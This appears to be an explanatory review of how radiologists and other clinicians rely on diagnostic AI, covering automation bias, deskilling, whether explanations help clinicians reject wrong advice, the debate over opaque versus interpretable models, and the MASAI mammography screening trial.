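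Searching less of an image isn't always harmful. In an earlier eye-tracking study of mammography by Gommers and colleagues, 12 radiologists covered less of the breast with AI but looked at the lesions for longer. RSNA (2025) reported that AI improved their accuracy, and Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reported similar reading times with and without it. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study on chest X-rays, found that radiologists who saw boxes around suspicious areas took longer and searched more of the lungs.

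### How much must readers gain elsewhere?

A large loss on the cancers that an AI system misses can still be a good trade if the system misses few of them. Let m be the share of cancers that the AI misses, L the points of sensitivity that readers lose on those cancers, and g the points they gain on the rest. The overall change in sensitivity is

(1 − m)g − mL

and readers break even when

g = mL / (1 − m).

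Suppose the AI misses 10% of cancers, and its advice lowers readers' detection rate on those cancers by 32 percentage points. Out of 1,000 cancers, the AI misses 100, and readers miss 32 of these that they would have found alone. To make up for this, they must find 32 more of the other 900, a gain of about 3.6 percentage points.

| Share of cancers the AI misses | Gain needed on the rest, if L = 32 |
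|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7 points |
| 10% | 3.6 points |
| 20% | 8.0 points |
| 35% | 17.2 points |

The last row is the share in the study by Taib and colleagues, where the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers. A test set with so many AI errors can't show whether the product helps overall.

In the letter-search experiment, participants with the reliable circles lost 21 points on the quarter of Ts that the circle missed, but gained 26 on the other three-quarters. The formula predicts an overall gain of about 14 points, and the actual gain was 15. In screening, the overall effect can be positive too. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) describes a randomised trial of 105,934 women in which sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% with standard double reading.

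The 32 points may not apply to other products. AI advice can make readers miss a cancer only if they would have found it alone, and the readers in this study had found 71% of the cancers that the AI missed. If another product misses mainly cancers that radiologists also miss, L will be small. The formula also leaves out unnecessary recalls. Even at the break-even point, 32 women benefit while the cancers of 32 other women go undetected.

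### Can clinicians lose the skill of reading without AI?

Automation bias affects readings made with AI. Clinicians who get used to AI might also become worse at reading without it, which researchers call deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors, with 27.6 years' experience on average, at four Polish centres that introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, in about the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from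 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, but the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed (0.062 and 0.063). So the missed growths may have been mostly less dangerous ones, although there were too few advanced adenomas to be sure.

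In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani points out that the number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas whether or not they had used AI. This objection is serious, especially because the study had no comparison centres without AI. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

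van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, suggest a kind of reallocation. Doctors with a reliable detector might spend less effort watching for growths and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. This would be harmless with the AI on, but not on the days when it was off. In their published reply, Budzyń and colleagues called their own work hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to determine whether the effect is genuine.

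A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
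| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. Both studies can be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any deskilling may wear off. The Norwegian trial also excluded polyps under 5 mm, and the Polish loss could have been mostly in small adenomas. The less experienced Norwegian doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

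It's uncertain how far this applies to radiology, because a colonoscopist has to steer the camera as well as interpret the picture, and might get worse at either.

### Trainees

A trainee who gets the AI's answer from the start may never acquire the skill that a veteran could lose, because the trainee has fewer chances to struggle with a difficult case, make a mistake and find out why. Kay Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, calls this "never-skilling".

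The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for or against it. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI but didn't clearly keep the improvement, so the AI helped them without teaching them much. But they had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so doctors who use AI from their first case might develop differently.

Keeping AI away from trainees would also deprive them of useful help. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* points out that junior readers gain the most from correct AI alerts but are the most susceptible to wrong ones.

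### Reading before seeing the AI's result

Wu and Pesapane both recommend that radiologists form their own view before seeing the AI's. This should prevent the AI from cutting a search short and make anchoring less likely. Moher and colleagues note that cues do more harm when they are visible from the start than when they appear after a first decision. Recording the first reading also turns an error of omission into an open disagreement, because a radiologist who has written down the 14 mm mass has to delete it deliberately to agree with the AI.

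A clinician who reads the image before seeing the AI's advice might still abandon her own reading. The residents who reassessed mammograms had given their own answer first, and some then changed it because they trusted the AI more than themselves. Reading first therefore offers less protection against self-doubt.

The main drawback is the extra time. If the second look takes 10 seconds, a session of 200 mammograms becomes 33 minutes longer, which could cancel much of the time a hospital hoped to save. The software must also hide its marks until the radiologist has committed to a reading. A triage device can't do this fully, because moving a case up the queue reveals that the AI flagged it as suspicious. Reading the scan twice may also help a radiologist in court, since mock jurors were more lenient towards one who had done so.

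### Showing when the AI is uncertain

Another remedy is to tell radiologists which AI results they can rely on. At the December 2026 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), researchers presented a system that sorts mammograms into three zones. One is for reliable positive results and one for reliable negative results. In the third, the uncertain zone, the system advises radiologists to rely on their own assessment. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports a mean sensitivity of 95% with this system, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. (The article's summary gives 93% for the first figure.)

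This is a large improvement, but the result is preliminary. Specificity and AUC didn't differ significantly between the conditions. Readers may have become more willing to recall women without getting better at telling cancers from healthy tissue, and a small study could miss the resulting loss of specificity. The proportion of cancers was also unrealistically high. Without AI, only 66.4% of the women whom readers cleared were free of cancer, compared with the more than 99% that would be expected in ordinary screening. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, says larger reader studies are needed.

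The system could make omission errors worse when it is confidently wrong. If a model relies on a shortcut and puts a cancer in the zone for reliable negatives, the radiologist gets an explicit assurance where a standard product would have shown nothing. The most important figure for a hospital is therefore how many cancers end up in that zone. The uncertain zone has a drawback too, because it withholds help in cases that the radiologist may also find difficult.

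### Lowering the alarm threshold

Taib and colleagues recommend setting thresholds so that the AI misses fewer cancers, because their readers were fairly good at dismissing false alarms. If a lower threshold cut the share of cancers the AI misses from 10% to 5%, the gain needed to break even would fall from 3.6 points to 1.7.

But a lower threshold also produces more marks, which the researchers advise against. Readers took a median of 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. The two recommendations are compatible only if the software improves. Lunit's threshold was already 10 out of 100, which leaves little room to lower it.

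More false alarms could also make readers take the marks less seriously. In the letter-search experiment, unreliable circles did no harm when they were wrong, but they didn't significantly improve the overall detection rate (67%, compared with 63% without circles). The chest X-ray experiment suggests that some radiologists would act on the extra false alarms and order unnecessary scans for healthy patients.

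### Training and local audits

Proposals for training are easier to find than tests of whether it works. Wu wants trainees to study cases in which the AI was wrong. Pesapane wants radiologists to notice when they are reading faster and to write a one-line note whenever they disagree with the AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI switched off, in simulation or in routine work. Patients seen during the routine-work sessions would lose whatever benefit the AI provides.

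Dratsch suggested to RSNA that automation bias might also decrease if radiologists felt accountable for their own decisions. But accountability could backfire if the AI's result is kept on record. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists recommended unnecessary scans for 86.0% of the false alarms when they believed the hospital would keep the AI's result, and for 80.5% when they believed it would be deleted. Bernstein and colleagues think radiologists feel safer agreeing with the AI when a disagreement would be on file. A log of disagreements might therefore work better as a private teaching record than as part of the patient's file.

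Even a well-trained radiologist needs to know how often her AI system misses cancers. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser recommends that each institution regularly test its system on data representative of its own patients, because software updates can change the system's performance. These tests would help, but they require a lot of data. If 5 in 1,000 screened women have cancer and the AI misses 10% of those cancers, a hospital needs the records of about 40,000 women to find 20 that the AI missed.

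## Do explanations help clinicians reject wrong AI advice?

An explanation should make a clinician more likely to follow an AI system when it is right and less likely to follow it when it is wrong. Reader studies usually report average accuracy with and without explanations, which can't show whether this happens because it mixes the two effects. Each time a clinician receives advice, there are four possible outcomes:

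| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | appropriate reliance | under-reliance |
| AI is wrong | over-reliance | appropriate reliance |

Suppose an AI system labels 100 moles as melanoma or harmless and gets 80 right. Without explanations, dermatologists follow 60 of the 80 right labels and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. Because there are only two possible diagnoses, rejecting a wrong label gives the right one. The dermatologists are therefore correct in the 60 cases where they follow a right label and the 10 where they reject a wrong one, or 70 in total.

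Suppose the developer adds a fluent paragraph of reasons, and the dermatologists then follow 72 of the right labels and 16 of the wrong ones. They are correct in 72 + 4 = 76 cases. With a list of signs instead, they might still follow 60 right labels but only 4 wrong ones, down from 10, which gives 60 + 16 = 76. Both explanations raise accuracy by six points, but only the list helps dermatologists reject wrong labels, because the paragraph leads them to follow 16 instead of 10.

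Researchers therefore have to report results separately for right and wrong advice. They also need each reader's answer without AI, as in studies of automation bias.

### What 51 studies measured

Few researchers have tested explanations this way. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies up to November 2025 in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging AI. They found 51 studies with 861 clinicians in total, but that count includes 118 participants they call non-experts.

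Of the 33 studies that explicitly measured trust or confidence, 24 found that explanations raised it. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions uncritically. Bergomi, Rezaeian, Natali and Gallée each led one of these six studies, and Cabitza led two.

| Led by | Clinicians | Explanation | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergomi | 10 | several formats, including SHAP | negative: 86% compliance with the AI, even on deliberately misclassified cases |
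| Rezaeian | 28 | increasingly detailed information about breast tumours | negative: more detail lowered accuracy |
| Natali | 16 | coloured heat maps | none |
| Gallée | 6 | scores for named signs, and prototypes | mixed: confidence rose for right and wrong predictions |
| Cabitza (2024) | 16 | similar cases | positive: accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% |
| Cabitza (2025) | 10 | evidence for and against a diagnosis | positive |

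These tests had 86 participants in total, and Cabitza also co-authored Natali's study, so the evidence on safety is much more limited than the evidence on trust. Higher trust does harm whenever the AI is wrong, so it isn't a benefit in itself.

Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 studies as having a high risk of bias, 13 a moderate risk and 8 a low risk. These ratings and their counts of study designs each add up to 52, one more than the number of studies in the review, so they may have counted one study twice. Even allowing for this discrepancy, most of the evidence is weak. The reviewers automatically rated any study with fewer than 10 clinicians as high-risk, and the median study had only 10.

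### Heat maps and a deliberately biased model

A large experiment outside the review tested heat maps with a model deliberately made unreliable. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned 457 hospital clinicians to see AI predictions with or without heat maps. The clinicians read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time.

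| Model | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Heat maps reduced the harm from the biased model by only about two points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped somewhat, made no difference or done slight harm, but they clearly didn't undo the damage. The participants worked in general hospital medicine, and radiologists might have been better at recognising an absurd map.

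But explanations didn't help radiologists in an earlier mammography experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, which Ud Din and colleagues discuss. In that experiment, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical descriptions reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers designed the explanations by hand, so a hospital can't use the result to predict how a particular product's heat maps would perform. But the result suggests that fixing the technical faults of heat maps might not be enough to reduce over-reliance.

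In a study by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map as well, though the last increase wasn't statistically significant. Of the decisions the neurosurgeons changed because of the explanation, 31% were changes to a wrong answer. The explanations therefore influenced individual decisions, even though average accuracy barely changed.

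### Named signs for melanoma

A clinician can dispute a named sign more easily than a coloured patch. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tested a program that names established signs of melanoma and highlights where it found them. Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed the same 16 moles twice, half of them melanomas, first with the program's prediction alone and later with the prediction and an explanation. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (P = 0.013).

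Each of the 16 moles counts for 6.25 percentage points, so the average gain was less than one extra correct answer for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Everyone saw the version with explanations second, so part of the gain may come from looking at the moles again.

The overall result doesn't show whether the dermatologists had become better at rejecting wrong advice, but this can be worked out for the 25 who used a dedicated eye-tracking device, because their results include both accuracy and agreement with the program. Of their 400 diagnoses in each round, the number that were correct rose from 336 to about 345, and the number that matched the program's prediction rose from 342 to 355. There were two possible diagnoses and the predictions were the same in both rounds, so the dermatologists followed right advice about 11 more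 times and wrong advice about 2 more times.

Such small changes could easily be due to chance, and the accuracy gain in this group wasn't statistically significant. The gain came from these dermatologists following more of the right advice, and the changes give no sign that the explanations helped them catch errors.

The program's design may be part of the reason. Like the breast-imaging system MedCBR, it predicts the diagnosis and the signs separately, so a dermatologist who finds a wrong sign can't conclude that the diagnosis is wrong too.

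The program also showed only its highest-confidence explanation. In an earlier study by the same group, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), dermatologists saw all the explanations, including doubtful ones. Their trust and confidence rose, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly over using AI without explanations. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the extra information may have confused them. Showing only one explanation is a reasonable response, but it may hide odd-looking signs that could have warned a dermatologist about a wrong diagnosis.

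Eye tracking showed that the dermatologists examined a case more closely when they disagreed with the program. With explanations, they averaged 22.7 fixations when they disagreed and 16.7 when they agreed. Without explanations, the averages were 19.6 and 14.2. This extra scrutiny helps only if a clinician already doubts the advice. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) gave physicians treatment advice with explanations for simulated patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

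### Reliance on a numerical estimate

When an AI system estimates a number, such as the age of a fetus, there is no obvious boundary between right and wrong advice. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the model's error with the clinician's. Let p₁ be the clinician's estimate before seeing the model's, p₂ the clinician's estimate afterwards, m the model's estimate and y the true value.

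- She relied on the model if she moved closer to it: |p₂ − m| < |p₁ − m|.
- Reliance was justified if the model was more accurate than she was: |m − y| < |p₁ − y|.

A clinician over-relies on a model if she relies on it when it is less accurate than she is, and under-relies on it if she doesn't rely on it when it is more accurate. Otherwise, her reliance is appropriate.

Suppose a fetus is 200 days old and a sonographer estimates 180. If the model estimates 205 and she moves to 190, her reliance is appropriate, but if she stays at 180, she is under-relying on the model. If the model estimates 150 and she moves to 170, she is over-relying on it.

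The definition can count an improved estimate as over-reliance. Suppose she first estimates 190 days, sees a model estimate of 215 and settles on 200, which is exactly right. This counts as over-reliance because the model's error was 15 days and her initial error was only 10. Nicolson and colleagues intended to measure whether relying on the model was justified, regardless of whether the estimate improved. The definition also treats a move of one day towards the model the same as complete acceptance.

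They used the measure in an experiment with nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar. Each participant estimated fetal age from the same 65 ultrasound images three times, at least a day apart. Participants worked without the model in the first round and saw its estimate in the second. In the third, they also saw similar parts of earlier images, with heat maps showing which areas the model had matched.

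| | Alone | With the estimate | With the estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

The estimate clearly helped, but the explanation had no significant effect on the average error, or on appropriate reliance (p = 0.3). Its effect varied widely between participants. Six improved when they saw explanations, two of them by 7.1 days, while four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. Because of this variation, the average improvement of 1.4 days has a margin of error of about 3 days, so the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit or a small harm. Practice may also have contributed to the improvement, since every participant saw the explanations last.

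Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to improve more. But nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit, so a hospital couldn't easily decide in advance which staff should see explanations.

The explanations may have suited some participants badly. Sonographers normally estimate age by measuring the fetus, and none reported having used heat maps to analyse images before. One complained that the highlighted areas often had no relation to the test image. Another lost interest in the algorithm and stopped looking at its predictions, which removed both the risk of over-relying on the model and any benefit from using it.

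### When rejecting right advice costs more

When given explanations, Nicolson's participants under-relied on the model about twice as often as they over-relied on it. A 2026 trial on brain haemorrhage in *The Lancet Digital Health*, with 50 experts and 75 novices, also found that under-reliance was a bigger problem than over-reliance.

Under-reliance can lead to more wrong diagnoses than over-reliance, even when clinicians are bad at spotting an AI system's errors. Suppose the system is right in 90 of 100 cases, and in 12 of those 90, readers who would have been wrong on their own reject its advice. In the other 10 cases, its wrong advice misleads readers 6 times. Under-reliance then leads to 12 wrong diagnoses and over-reliance to only 6, although the readers followed more than half of the wrong advice.

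The haemorrhage result is therefore a reason to help clinicians accept correct advice, but it isn't evidence that explanations help them reject wrong advice. If correct advice with an explanation improves their accuracy, that gain belongs in the top row of the table of outcomes. A trial has to measure separately how clinicians respond to wrong advice, which is the bottom row.

The two kinds of mistake can also have very different consequences. A missed haemorrhage may kill a patient, whereas a false alarm may lead only to another scan. So a hospital needs more than a correct count of lost diagnoses to decide which kind of reliance to worry about most.

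### Four kinds of explanation in dermatology

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of explanation types. It is the preprint of a study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the AI's prediction and confidence either alone or with a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images or a written explanation by GPT-4V.

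In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether moles were melanomas. Each saw 12 photographs, and the AI classified 10 of them correctly. The table shows how their accuracy changed with AI, in percentage points, as reported in the preprint.

| Explanation | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
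| similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| written | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations had the best overall result, even though they did the most harm when the AI was wrong, because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. Choosing a method by average accuracy would therefore favor the explanations that misled people most. If people behaved the same way with a less accurate AI, showing the AI's prediction alone would do better on average only if the AI were wrong in more than about 42% of cases.

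One written explanation for a wrong diagnosis of melanoma was that the two halves of a harmless mole didn't match. Asymmetry is a sign of melanoma, and the mole did look irregular, so a lay person had little chance of spotting the mistake.

The second experiment tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task. They could enter up to three diagnoses for each photograph, and the photographs covered 34 skin conditions. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points overall. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy changed by no more than about 2 percentage points with any type of explanation.

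Accounts of the published article emphasise that physicians resisted wrong AI advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department, reports that their accuracy held steady when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, writes that wrong advice didn't mislead clinicians. The preprint's abstract goes further, claiming that physicians benefited whether or not the AI was right, but the preprint's results show essentially no change when the AI was wrong.

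The physicians' steady accuracy is weak evidence that they resisted wrong advice. They were right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. It could lower the lay people's accuracy far more, because they started at 69.7%. The physicians could also choose from hundreds of diseases, so a physician who switched from her own wrong diagnosis to a different wrong one suggested by the AI would have followed bad advice without any change in her accuracy.

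The physicians' results also suggest considerable under-reliance on the AI. For the four main conditions in the study, the AI was right about 80% of the time, but the physicians included the right diagnosis among their three answers only about 60% of the time, so they must have left out at least a quarter of the AI's right answers. Some of their apparent resistance to wrong advice may be a general reluctance to follow the AI.

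Zewe also reports that physicians did best with the prediction alone. In the preprint, their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 points with a written explanation, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.268). Xu and colleagues did find that with written explanations, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI. This could help a physician decide when to ask a dermatologist, even if it doesn't improve her own diagnosis.

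### Does expertise protect clinicians?

Xu and colleagues warn against comparing the two experiments directly because the tasks were different, so the difference in results doesn't establish that medical training protects people from misleading explanations. They therefore also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. A larger proportion of the students than of the physicians were "deferential", meaning that they were right only when the AI was right.

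This comparison is fairer, but the result may reflect knowledge of skin disease as well as a tendency to defer. Each participant saw only two or three photographs with wrong advice. A physician with an accuracy of 11.5% who ignored the AI completely would get two such photographs wrong 78% of the time (0.885 × 0.885), and could then meet the definition of deferential. Students who know less dermatology would be even more likely to get them wrong on their own.

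Other experiments also leave the role of experience uncertain. Chanda and colleagues found no correlation between dermatologists' experience and how much they gained from explanations. Nicolson and colleagues cite work by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations helped non-specialists reading X-rays but didn't significantly help specialists. These experiments measured gains in accuracy, and a clinician who gains little from explanations isn't necessarily good at rejecting wrong advice.

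### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues also randomly varied when participants saw the AI's advice. The human-first groups made a diagnosis and then saw the advice. The AI-first groups saw the advice with the photograph, made a diagnosis, and then reconsidered it with the advice hidden.

The order made no statistically significant difference to final accuracy in either experiment. The share of deferential lay people was 8.4 points higher when the AI's advice came first, but not significantly so. The largest increase among physicians was 19.0 points, with written explanations. Columbia DBMI describes this as a weak point in the physicians' resilience.

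The 19-point increase may be real, but it amounts to only three or four physicians, because the 153 physicians were divided among eight combinations of explanation and order, with about 19 in each group. Also, only the human-first groups could see the AI's advice when they gave their final answers.

The preprint recommends that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. This is sensible as a general precaution against automation bias. The preprint's experiment adds some support, but it doesn't show that this order makes clinicians more accurate overall.

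### Are some kinds of explanation safer?

Ud Din and colleagues think that showing similar cases and naming signs are more promising ways to explain a diagnosis than heat maps. They base this partly on a comparison of separate studies of prostate MRI. In one, 10 radiologists rated heat maps and related methods poorly. In another, seven radiologists reported better understanding and trust with an interactive system that named signs, and they scored the scans more accurately. The studies differed in design and in the radiologists who took part, so the difference in results may not be due to the type of explanation.

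Comparisons within a single experiment are less encouraging. When the AI was wrong, Xu's lay participants lost 17.0 points when shown similar images and 15.3 when shown heat maps. In the chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues, clinicians who saw only written reasons did worse when the advice was wrong than those who saw heat maps. Neither experiment tested a list of signs that clinicians could check against professional criteria. Chanda and colleagues tested named signs, but compared them only with a prediction that had no explanation.

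The two positive safety tests in the review also changed how clinicians worked. One showed them similar cases to compare with the patient's, and the other made them weigh evidence for and against a diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues think these methods work because they make clinicians actively compare alternatives. If so, a list of signs will help only if clinicians compare it with the image, and glancing at a list such as "irregular, spiculated, high density" could make them more confident in a wrong answer.

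## Does a system proven in trials still need to be checkable?

If explanations rarely help clinicians catch an AI system's mistakes, a hospital could stop asking for them and instead require the developer to show, ideally in a randomised trial, that patients do at least as well with the system as without it. Philosophers, doctors and computer scientists disagree about whether such evidence is enough.

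### The case for validation

The philosopher Alex John London made an influential argument for validation in 2019. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, set it out in order to answer it. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Doctors already rely on treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood.
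2. If doctors may use a drug because it works, they may use an opaque AI system because it works.
3. Interpretable systems tend to be less accurate than opaque ones, and less accurate diagnosis puts patients at risk.
4. So, without concrete assurance of some compensating benefit, a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice".

Hatherley and colleagues consider the first two steps a powerful objection to banning opaque systems. But they point out that interpretable systems could still have advantages that justify preferring them. A doctor choosing between two equally effective drugs might reasonably pick the one she understands.

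Durán and Jongsma (2021) use the theory of knowledge to reach a conclusion similar to London's. They argue that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, and that testing can show an algorithm is reliable even if it is opaque. A doctor can therefore be justified in believing the algorithm's result, but she still has to work out what is best for the patient before acting on it. One difficulty with this argument is that reliability depends on which cases are counted. A system could be reliable for mammograms in general but unreliable for one rare type of cancer, and the doctor may not know whether her patient has that type.

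Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that existing explanation methods can't be trusted to explain a decision about an individual patient, and that thorough validation is a more direct way to make AI safe. They therefore advise against requiring explanations. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximate explanation can improve users' understanding of a system and make clinicians and AI more accurate together. The reader studies support the claim about accuracy only in some settings, and they give little sign that the gain comes from clinicians rejecting wrong advice.

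### The case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin also distrusts post-hoc explanations, but concludes that developers should build models that don't need them. Hatherley and colleagues report her 2019 argument, which has these steps:

1. A post-hoc explanation only approximates what an opaque model does, so it can mislead.
2. Interpretable models can often match opaque ones, particularly when the data consist of meaningful features such as age or blood pressure.
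3. Developers who understand a model can process their data better next time, which may make the interpretable model the more accurate one.
4. So nobody should use an opaque model for high-stakes decisions unless someone has shown that no interpretable model can match its accuracy.

The second step is harder to defend for images, because a single pixel means nothing to a radiologist. Rudin and a co-author do cite image studies in which interpretable designs lost little accuracy, and the breast-imaging models that worked through named signs lost at most 0.017 in AUC. But some of those models may have kept their accuracy through leakage, which would make them less interpretable than they look.

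London would accept a less accurate model if its other benefits made up for the loss, and Rudin would accept an opaque one if no interpretable model matched it. They disagree mainly about who has to provide the evidence. Rudin's rule requires a company selling an opaque mammography system to show that an interpretable one can't do as well, while London's requires a company selling a slightly less accurate interpretable system to show that patients gain something in return.

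Hatherley and colleagues argue that an accurate diagnosis helps a patient only if a clinician acts on it. They cite research in which people were more likely to reject good advice from an algorithm they found opaque. Suppose clinicians reading alone would misdiagnose 100 patients. An opaque system diagnoses 90 of them correctly, but clinicians accept only 60% of its corrections, so 54 patients benefit. An interpretable system diagnoses only 80 correctly, but clinicians accept 75% of its corrections, so 60 benefit. Always preferring the more accurate system could then lead to avoidable deaths too.

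The example works only if clinicians accept more of the right advice without also accepting more of the wrong advice. In several of the experiments described earlier, explanations didn't have that effect. Interpretable systems can also be accurate without benefiting patients. This is a good reason to test any system, interpretable or not, in trials where clinicians use it and researchers measure patient outcomes.

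### Is an opaque AI system like a drug?

As with drugs, a convincing theory can't replace a trial. Surgeons once removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they believed this would prevent recurrence, but trials later showed they were wrong. A radiologist who trusts a model because its reasoning sounds sensible could make a similar mistake.

But a drug can work whatever the doctor thinks of it, as aspirin does for a headache. A diagnostic model's output, such as "Malignant, 94%", is a claim about the patient, and it has no effect until someone decides whether to believe it.

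A laboratory test is a closer comparison. Doctors order blood tests without knowing the chemistry in detail. But when a result doesn't fit the patient, they know some common causes of error, such as a damaged sample, and can take a new one. Running the same mammogram through the same classifier would normally produce the same score.

Doctors also get feedback on many drugs. If a patient's mood doesn't improve on lithium, she and her doctor can notice and change the treatment. But when an AI system and a radiologist both miss a woman's cancer, it may go undetected until she has symptoms a year or two later.

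According to Hatherley and colleagues, some defenders of opaque systems argue that human reasoning is opaque too, and that people often invent their reasons afterwards. A radiologist who says she recalled a patient because of radiating lines may be mistaken about what caught her attention. But a colleague can ask her to point to the lines and check whether they are there.

Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how someone reached a judgment, from a justification, which gives reasons why the judgment is a good one. A list of signs that a radiologist can confirm may justify category 4C even if the model reached it some other way. In that case, the list supports this diagnosis but gives her little idea of how well the model will do on the next patient.

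### The MASAI trial

The best evidence that an AI system can work without giving reasons comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), the Swedish randomised trial of 105,934 women mentioned earlier. It compared AI-supported screening with standard double reading, in which two radiologists assess each mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the procedure and an interim analysis of about 80,000 of the women.

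The AI system, Transpara 1.7.0, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, they first read the images without marks, then with marks on suspicious calcifications and soft-tissue lesions, each with its own score. Lång and colleagues do not mention the system describing a lesion's shape or margin, or giving reasons for any score.

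The radiologists decided which women to recall. They were told to recall women whose examinations were in the highest 1% of risk unless the AI was obviously wrong. In the interim analysis, 490 examinations were in this group. The radiologists recalled 189 of the women, of whom 136 had cancer, and cleared the other 301 even though the AI had placed them in its highest risk group.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

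| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers detected at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

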